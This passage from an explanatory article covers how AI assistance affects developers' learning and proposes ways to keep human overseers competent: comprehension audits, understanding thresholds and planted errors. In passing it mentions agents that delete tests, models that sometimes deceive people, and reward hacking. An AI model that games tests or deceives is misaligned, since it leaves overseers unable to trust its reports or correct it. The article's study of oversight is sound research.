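Each developer had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that kept counting while other functions ran. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that had access to their code and could write the whole solution on request.

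Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested finding bugs, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library, all of which people need to supervise AI-written code. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group that had used AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.010). The AI group had finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). A pilot with 20 people had found a larger gap in quiz scores.

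The main study's gap was widest on questions about debugging, perhaps because developers without AI ran into more errors. In screen recordings, the median was three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors came from misusing Trio, and to fix them developers had to work out how the library handles tasks that have to wait.

Shen and Tamkin also sorted the developers who had AI by how they used it.

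| Way of using the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking the AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

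The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, almost the same as the developers without AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so those keener to learn may have asked more questions. Simply spending more time with the code didn't seem to help, since people who typed the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

The experiment took about an hour and covered one library, which the participants didn't need to learn for their jobs, so it can't show what years of AI use do to an engineer. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do the work on their own to harm learning more than a chat assistant, because the user has to do even less, but they didn't test this. Help from a person might also have reduced learning, but the experiment had no group that received it.

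### When AI help builds skill

Other controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI raises immediate performance but leaves later unaided performance unchanged or lower, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). The results vary substantially with how people interact with the AI, and the paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. It argues that current data on AI adoption show much more clearly how people use their existing skills than whether newcomers are gaining any.

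Many developers believe that AI helps them learn. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), 119 survey respondents, including experienced developers, reported using it to learn new technologies. But a high proportion also found that AI made the learning curve steeper, and some participants were uneasy about independently applying what they had learned. These self-reports are weak evidence about whether developers gained skill. There is better evidence from the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions, because they then solved new puzzles unaided, though that study had no comparison group.

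So AI can probably teach people well if they still have to do some of the thinking. For overseers, it also matters whether they can check what they are taught. A developer who learns Trio from GPT-4o can run the code to see whether the explanation was right. Someone who learns about a model's behavior from the model itself has much less to check the explanation against, however good the teaching is.

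### Overseers who get out of practice

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise agents, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight requires scepticism, a habit of looking for evidence, and an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing. An agent that plans, carries out and reports on the work gives its user few chances to practise these. As agents improve, people intervene less often, so they are most out of practice when a rare and serious failure occurs.

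The evidence for this comes from self-reports, studies of older forms of automation, and early research on AI use, including an essay-writing experiment that recorded people's brain activity. None of this research followed overseers over months to see whether they caught fewer of an agent's errors. The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. These points suggest that adapting will be difficult, but they don't rule it out.

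Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include regular work without AI, moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and planting known errors in an agent's output. A reviewer who missed a planted error might get a break or more training. Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Losing trust matters less when people already have reason to doubt the agent's reports, but the organisation would have to tell reviewers about the practice and remove every planted error afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results in performance reviews.

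### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a floor for human understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least that a person in a particular role can understand and still do three things:

- find unsupported steps and contradictions in an AI's output, even when it sounds right
- rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, without the AI's help, when something fails
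- recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop or ask someone more senior

Below the threshold, a person can still approve the system's work, but that approval isn't real oversight. Being good at one of the three doesn't make up for being unable to do another. People can meet the threshold without doing all the work by hand. A developer, for example, can forget a language's exact syntax but has to know what must stay true in the program and how it could fail.

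No single number marks how much understanding is enough, so Lin and colleagues want each institution to write down what its people must understand, test them on it without AI, and describe what failure would look like. In these tests, software engineers might diagnose planted bugs or trace the causes of a past breakdown, and doctors might review patient charts that contain deliberate errors.

For the overnight job, an examiner could remove the account lockout from a copy of the login system and see whether the engineer notices. The engineer would then explain, with the agent switched off, what should happen after five wrong passwords and which changes should always require a second reviewer.

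The proposal offers no data, and its weakest claim is that oversight tends to collapse suddenly at a threshold. Oversight might instead decline gradually, and researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly as they delegated more of their work to find out. If the decline is gradual, the pass mark becomes a policy choice about how many missed errors an organisation will accept.

The right test also depends on what the understanding is for. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI generates its outputs. An engineer could know the login system thoroughly and have no idea why the agent deletes tests. Knowing the login system is enough to catch the missing lockout, but not to predict what the agent will do in another project.

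### Questioning the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would turn this idea into a procedure with consequences. An audit covers a contribution, which is any meaningful piece of research or engineering that someone is accountable for, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may combine the work of hundreds of agents, but the person who directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for it, even if they wrote little or none of it.

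1. Auditors choose a contribution, either at random or because of a warning sign, such as a team producing three times as much code with fewer review comments per line.
2. They study the code, experiments and records without telling the people responsible.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps ninety minutes. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers.
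4. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it could fail, and follow up on the answers.
5. They grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
6. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed it.

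A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. The team could appeal, but the pause on releases would stay in force during the appeal. The company would not discipline individuals or give them poor performance reviews for failing, because that would give them a reason to hide what they didn't know.

No single person has to understand everything, but each important aspect of the work must have at least one team member who can answer questions about it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* similarly describes collective understanding as held by people with complementary knowledge who can find and combine what they know, and renew it when someone leaves. A folder of AI-written documents that nobody has read wouldn't count as collective understanding.

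In a fictional example, a team has built a system that runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best model. Its leader describes the design well and says that the ranking excludes any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win partly on results it never produced. The team doesn't know whether this has happened, so it fails. Until the auditor's follow-up, every routine sign had looked healthy, and a person had reviewed every code change. (Claude Fable generated the example, and Bodkin and colleagues edited it.)

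Audits test understanding rather than the quality of the research. In a second example, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis of an odd test result, because they can explain what was done and why. The auditors also don't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. A company could therefore pass every audit and still not know why its model sometimes deceives people. But it would know how it built and tested the model, which should help people notice when a test is missing something.

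### How many audits are enough

Suppose a fraction f of all contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors pick contributions at random. Each audit has a 1 − f chance of finding no failure. If the results are independent, the chance that n audits all find nothing is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a probability of at least p of finding one or more failures, the auditors need:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ p

(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p

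Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − f), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest number of audits, rounded up to a whole number:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

If a quarter of the work would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75), or 16.008. Sixteen audits fall just short, so they need 17. Bodkin and colleagues give these figures for other failure rates:

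| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

As with spot checks on a long contract, the number of audits needed doesn't depend on the total amount of work, so a company whose agents doubled its output would still need only 17. This is the method's main strength when volume grows faster than staff.

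Detecting a widespread problem is much easier than finding every instance of it. If a company finished 2,000 contributions in a quarter and 500 of them would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random would find about four of the 500. A single failure is also weak evidence of how common the problem is, because 17 audits would find at least one 58% of the time even if only 5% of the work would fail. If 15% would fail, 17 audits would still find no failures about 6% of the time.

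### Review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that people are paying less attention to code, though they have not tried an audit. They studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. In these projects, other people can comment on a developer's proposed change before it becomes part of the program.

By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of proposed changes carried traces of AI use. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024.

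People reviewed about 80% of changes without detected AI use, the same share as before. The review rate for changes with detected AI use was about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors. The rate was lowest for 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes. The rate for these accounts fell from around 50% to below 30%, though only to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

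Among the changes that people reviewed, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code also fell, to 46% of the early 2024 rate for changes with no detected AI use and to 36% for changes with detected AI use.

If the amount of code nearly tripled while comments per line fell to around 40% of their old rate, then by a rough calculation the total number of comments stayed about the same or rose slightly. This suggests that reviewers were doing at least as much work as before, but gave roughly the same attention to far more code. However, the two figures come from different groups of developers, and automated tools may have been catching small faults that people used to point out.

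Comments are also a poor measure of understanding, because a reviewer can understand a good change and have nothing to add. Public projects may differ from the internal work of AI companies. These figures are therefore a reason to try comprehension audits, but they don't show how many teams would fail.

### Passing without understanding

Authors might cram before the meeting. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors can ask for notes written when the decision was made. Cramming has some benefit, since a team that studies its work for two days understands it better afterwards. But a team that crams from the model's own summary may confidently repeat the model's mistakes, and cramming for an audit doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the work that isn't audited.

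People might also secretly use AI during the audit. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to a platform that let them watch recordings of participants' screens, which suggests that auditors should question people face to face or supervise them closely.

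The sampling rule assumes that an audit always detects a lack of understanding. If half of the teams that should fail passed, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and the auditors would need 35 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With 17 audits, the chance would be about 90%.

The auditors' knowledge is harder to protect. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI to learn about a contribution, provided they understand it well enough to run the meeting themselves. But if the auditor and the team both learned the code from Claude, they could share a misunderstanding, and the team's wrong answers would sound right to the auditor. In the fictional example, the auditor caught the mistake by asking to see the code. Auditors could do this routinely, or ask the team to predict what a program will do and then run it.

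Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, taking about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the company's. They want auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audits didn't work. The pilot could test this by including some people who had no part in the work and had only read an AI summary of it. If they passed too, the audit would be measuring something other than understanding.

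### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to rely too much on the system, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output.

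The article doesn't specify how much understanding is enough, and it doesn't require any particular overseer to be tested. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, but not writing code inside an AI laboratory. For the listed uses, the Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 14 apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this by up to 16 months, to December 2027, so the duty may take effect later than originally planned.

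### Should development wait for people to understand it?

Bodkin and colleagues want human understanding to be a condition of continuing to develop a system. They argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and cite a 2024 statement by an international group of AI scientists that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues think AI reviewers shouldn't replace human understanding until someone makes a strong case that this would be safe.

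Others are working towards AI research that needs no human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues describe one such research programme and a startup called Recursive that uses automated review to detect reward hacking. Both acknowledge that safety is still unsolved.

The best argument for relying on verified results is that it often works, as it does with computer-checked proofs. Requiring people to understand everything would also mean giving up, or at least delaying, results that are correct but too complicated to explain. A company that paused would fall behind competitors that didn't. Bodkin and colleagues recognise that this creates pressure to weaken the audits, and they would prefer a rule that binds all the leading companies.

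However, a verified result is useful only if people chose the right thing to verify, as the passing tests after the overnight job showed. Better checks reduce how much people have to understand, but people still have to know what each check can't detect. For example, comparing test names would miss a test that kept its name but no longer checks anything.

Both sides could accept a narrower condition than a full comprehension audit. Before a release, someone would have to explain, without AI, what each check covers, what it would miss and what would make them stop. For converting test files, this might take ten minutes. For a new frontier model, it would be much harder, because nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong. In such cases, verified results are least sufficient on their own, and pausing until people understand more is easiest to justify.
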